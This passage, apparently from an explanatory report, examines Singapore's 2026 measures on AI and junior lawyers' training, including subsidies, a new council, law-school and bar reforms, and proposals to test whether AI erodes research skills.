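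The problem is hard because legal research is both rote work and training. A firm will automate it if it treats research as rote work, and keeping it as training means paying someone to do it.

So far, government money has supported automation. One grant covers half of a law firm's first-year cost of adopting approved legal technology, including AI, up to S$45,000 a year. The ministry has funded such technology since 2017, so the subsidy isn't a response to Menon, but it does make automation cheaper relative to training people. Doing the week-long training exercise once a month would use about S$7,500 of an associate's annual pay, so the largest grant would cover six associates if firms could spend it that way.

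A separate pilot, the Legal Innovation and Future-Readiness Transformation initiative (LIFT), gives firms consultants who recommend software and help them change how they work. It began in June 2025, and 23 firms had joined by September 2026, according to Pillai.

### A council, a review and a code

In *Closing Address by Minister for Law and Second Minister for Home Affairs*, Tong told the July 2026 symposium that the FLPC would establish a Singapore Council on AI for Legal Excellence (SCALE). It will bring together leaders from the profession, academia, technology companies, in-house practice and the public sector. They will study how AI is changing legal work, jobs and skills, as well as law firms' structures and business models, and will strengthen AI education and training.

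The study of jobs and skills could test Menon's premise, for example by comparing first-year lawyers' timesheets from before and after a firm adopted AI. The work on business models could examine who pays for a junior's unbilled hours. AsiaOne's *Legal profession at 'critical inflection point', says Edwin Tong* (2026) reported that the council is supposed to build an "evidence-based understanding" of what is changing. But Tong named no members and gave no timetable, and as of early December 2026 the council doesn't appear to have published anything.

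Tong's one specific proposal for the council was to explore whether lawyers should spend part of their required continuing professional development on technology and AI courses. This would be one of the few binding measures. As described, however, it would make lawyers better at using AI but give them no more practice at research.

He also announced that his ministry would review legal education. One idea is for law students to spend a semester or two in legal practice, such as at a law firm or with the Public Defender's Office, instead of the few weeks or months typical now. Students would see far more of real practice, but they might not do more research and drafting if firms no longer give those tasks to beginners.

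Another idea is a code or guide on sustainable practice, covering how firms supervise juniors, give them feedback and entrust them with responsibility. It would have no legal force either. SAL's Advocacy Pledge 2.0, which is voluntary, encourages firms to give young lawyers structured chances to argue in court, with supervision and feedback.

In September, Pillai came closer than any other official to recommending what Menon calls deliberate friction. He told new lawyers to read real cases instead of summaries and to write their own arguments, even if it takes years. But he also said that AI could take "first-pass research and first drafts off a desk, whether junior or senior", and his announcements were mostly about adopting AI, including an online marketplace to make good tools cheaper. Juniors who follow his advice about reading cases will have to find the time themselves or persuade their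 firms to provide it.

He also welcomed an agreement between SAL, the Singapore Mediation Centre and the Institute for HR Professionals to support training and job redesign for lawyers and paralegals. Job redesign could reserve some research for juniors or move them out of research altogether.

### Law schools and bar training

The National University of Singapore's law faculty has gone furthest in putting foundational skills first. According to *NUS Law joins Legora's legal AI scholars programme* (Laguilles, 2026), the faculty's students and teachers will get free access to Legora, a commercial AI platform for research, document review and drafting. Students will start using it only after learning to read cases closely and build a sound argument. The faculty also plans to teach them when to use AI and how to assess its output.

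Tan Cheng Han, the faculty's chief strategy officer and president of the Law Society, said that good lawyering "still starts with reading cases closely".

The policy makes sense because the evidence of harm is strongest for beginners who let AI do a task they haven't learned. Laguilles doesn't report when students will get access or how the faculty will decide they are ready. The faculty can withhold only Legora, so a first-year student can still ask a public chatbot to summarise every case on the reading list, and her teachers may not find out unless they test her without AI.

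Legora has an interest in training future customers on its product. Its regional vice president said NUS had chosen "the platform those graduates will use in practice" and that Legora's staff would work with the faculty to identify where the fundamentals still need to come first.

According to Tong, NUS also uses chatbots to simulate witnesses so that students can practise cross-examination, and Singapore Management University (SMU) has courses on AI in legal practice. SMU belongs to the Legora programme too. Tong gave no example from the country's third law school, at the Singapore University of Social Sciences.

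Part B of the bar course, which law graduates take before admission, includes an exam in Law and Technology, according to Singapore Management University. One of the university's academics is the principal examiner. Knowing about technology is useful, but an exam in which candidates research a question and write a memo without AI would better guard against the loss of skills Menon warned about.

Starting in 2025, Singapore lengthened the period of supervised practice before admission from six months to a year, the largest recent change to bar training. A committee had recommended the extension in 2018, for reasons unrelated to AI. A trainee could in principle get twice as much practice at foundational tasks. But Tong told the symposium that a longer period won't produce better lawyers if the training remains poor, and "might make it worse". A trainee whose firm uses AI for all its research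 could spend the extra six months checking AI-written memos.

### How many measures replace the lost practice?

The table sorts the main measures by what they address. It leaves out the committee and the council, which study the problem rather than train anyone.

| Measure | Run by | Status | Mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide on generative AI | Ministry of Law | Published March 2026 | AI fluency |
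| AI guides, clinics and courses | SAL, with Microsoft and IMDA | Under way | AI fluency |
| Courses on AI in practice | SMU | Under way | AI fluency |
| Junior Lawyer Professional Certification Programme | SAL | Under way | General training |
| LexLearn | SAL | Pilot | General training |
| LIFTED | SAL | In use | General training |
| Advocacy Pledge 2.0 | SAL | Some firms have joined | General training |
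| Simulated witnesses | NUS | In use | General training |
| Year-long practice training | Law firms and other legal offices | Since 2025 | General training, plus foundational tasks if the firm provides them |
| Young Independent Counsel Scheme | The courts | Widened by April 2026 | Advocacy, plus some research |
| Legora after core skills | NUS | Announced November 2026 | Foundational tasks, then AI fluency |

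Only the NUS policy is clearly designed to protect practice in foundational tasks from AI, and it preserves students' existing practice rather than adding more. It also stops applying at graduation, before the years when lawyers have traditionally learned most of their trade. The independent counsel scheme gives a few young lawyers demanding research, and the longer training period may give all young lawyers more such work, depending on the firm.

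AI fluency training is still worthwhile, because a good course might teach lawyers to use AI to understand a problem instead of having it write everything. But learning to write better prompts does not teach a lawyer to notice when a relevant case is missing.

None of the 2026 measures requires a firm to give juniors unaided practice. Under the courts' guide, lawyers can be sanctioned for misusing AI in court matters, but firms can't be sanctioned for failing to train them. The longer training period is compulsory for admission to the bar, but it ends before trainees become junior lawyers.

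The ministry may already have a way to require such practice. If it can reserve part of lawyers' continuing education for AI courses, it could also reserve a few hours for researching a problem without AI and discussing the result with a senior lawyer. Complying would not put a firm at a disadvantage, because its rivals would have to do the same.

According to the Singapore Academy of Law, practitioners repeatedly raised concerns about AI's effect on apprenticeship at the July symposium, which nearly 300 people attended. They wanted juniors to be required to question and verify AI output, and senior lawyers to have structured opportunities to explain their strategy and corrections. The FLPC will consider these ideas, some of which need feasibility studies or pilots first. Practitioners seem to have published little criticism of the training schemes themselves, perhaps because several are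 so new.

### Is anyone measuring skill?

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published results showing whether any of these programmes made junior lawyers better at research, drafting or checking. The Ministry of Law doesn't directly track AI's effect on juniors' workload, which Low had asked about. Its reply in May cited a 2025 survey of law firms that had adopted legal technology in the previous year, of which 90% reported gains in manpower efficiency and 82% in revenue.

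Efficiency is a poor guide to whether juniors are learning. A firm that automates all its research will become more efficient even if its associates never learn to do research themselves. Efficiency gains could therefore be largest at the firms where the loss of skills Menon warns about is worst.

The Legal Profession Observatory, a joint initiative of the Singapore Academy of Law (SAL) and Singapore Management University, could fill the gap. Menon said it would provide the data needed to evaluate the profession's reforms over time. Sushil Nair, his successor, told the symposium that the profession should test its solutions, evaluate the outcomes and refine them, according to SAL. The Observatory could use surveys to evaluate most of the reforms, which concern whether lawyers stay in practice and how firms treat them, but it would have to test lawyers to find out whether AI is eroding their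 skills.

One way would be to give a sample of each year's new lawyers a research problem to solve without AI and a memo with planted errors to check, then test them again after one and three years. SAL could run the tests through its certification programme for juniors. The tests would have to change each year so that lawyers couldn't pass on the answers, and a small group of experienced lawyers should take each new version to gauge its difficulty.

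IMDA and the technology company Scale AI, with the ministry's support, have already built such a test for AI, a benchmark of how well language models understand Singapore law. Pillai said in September that they would publish the method and main findings within a few months. Since the published legal research tests cover American law, the results should help firms judge how much checking their tools need, but they won't show whether the firms' lawyers can do that checking.

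Nearly all new lawyers already use AI, so the Observatory is too late to get a baseline from before AI, but it could compare juniors at firms that adopt AI at different times. The LIFT pilot would be a convenient place to start, because the ministry knows which firms have joined and plans to assess the programme after it closes in early 2027.
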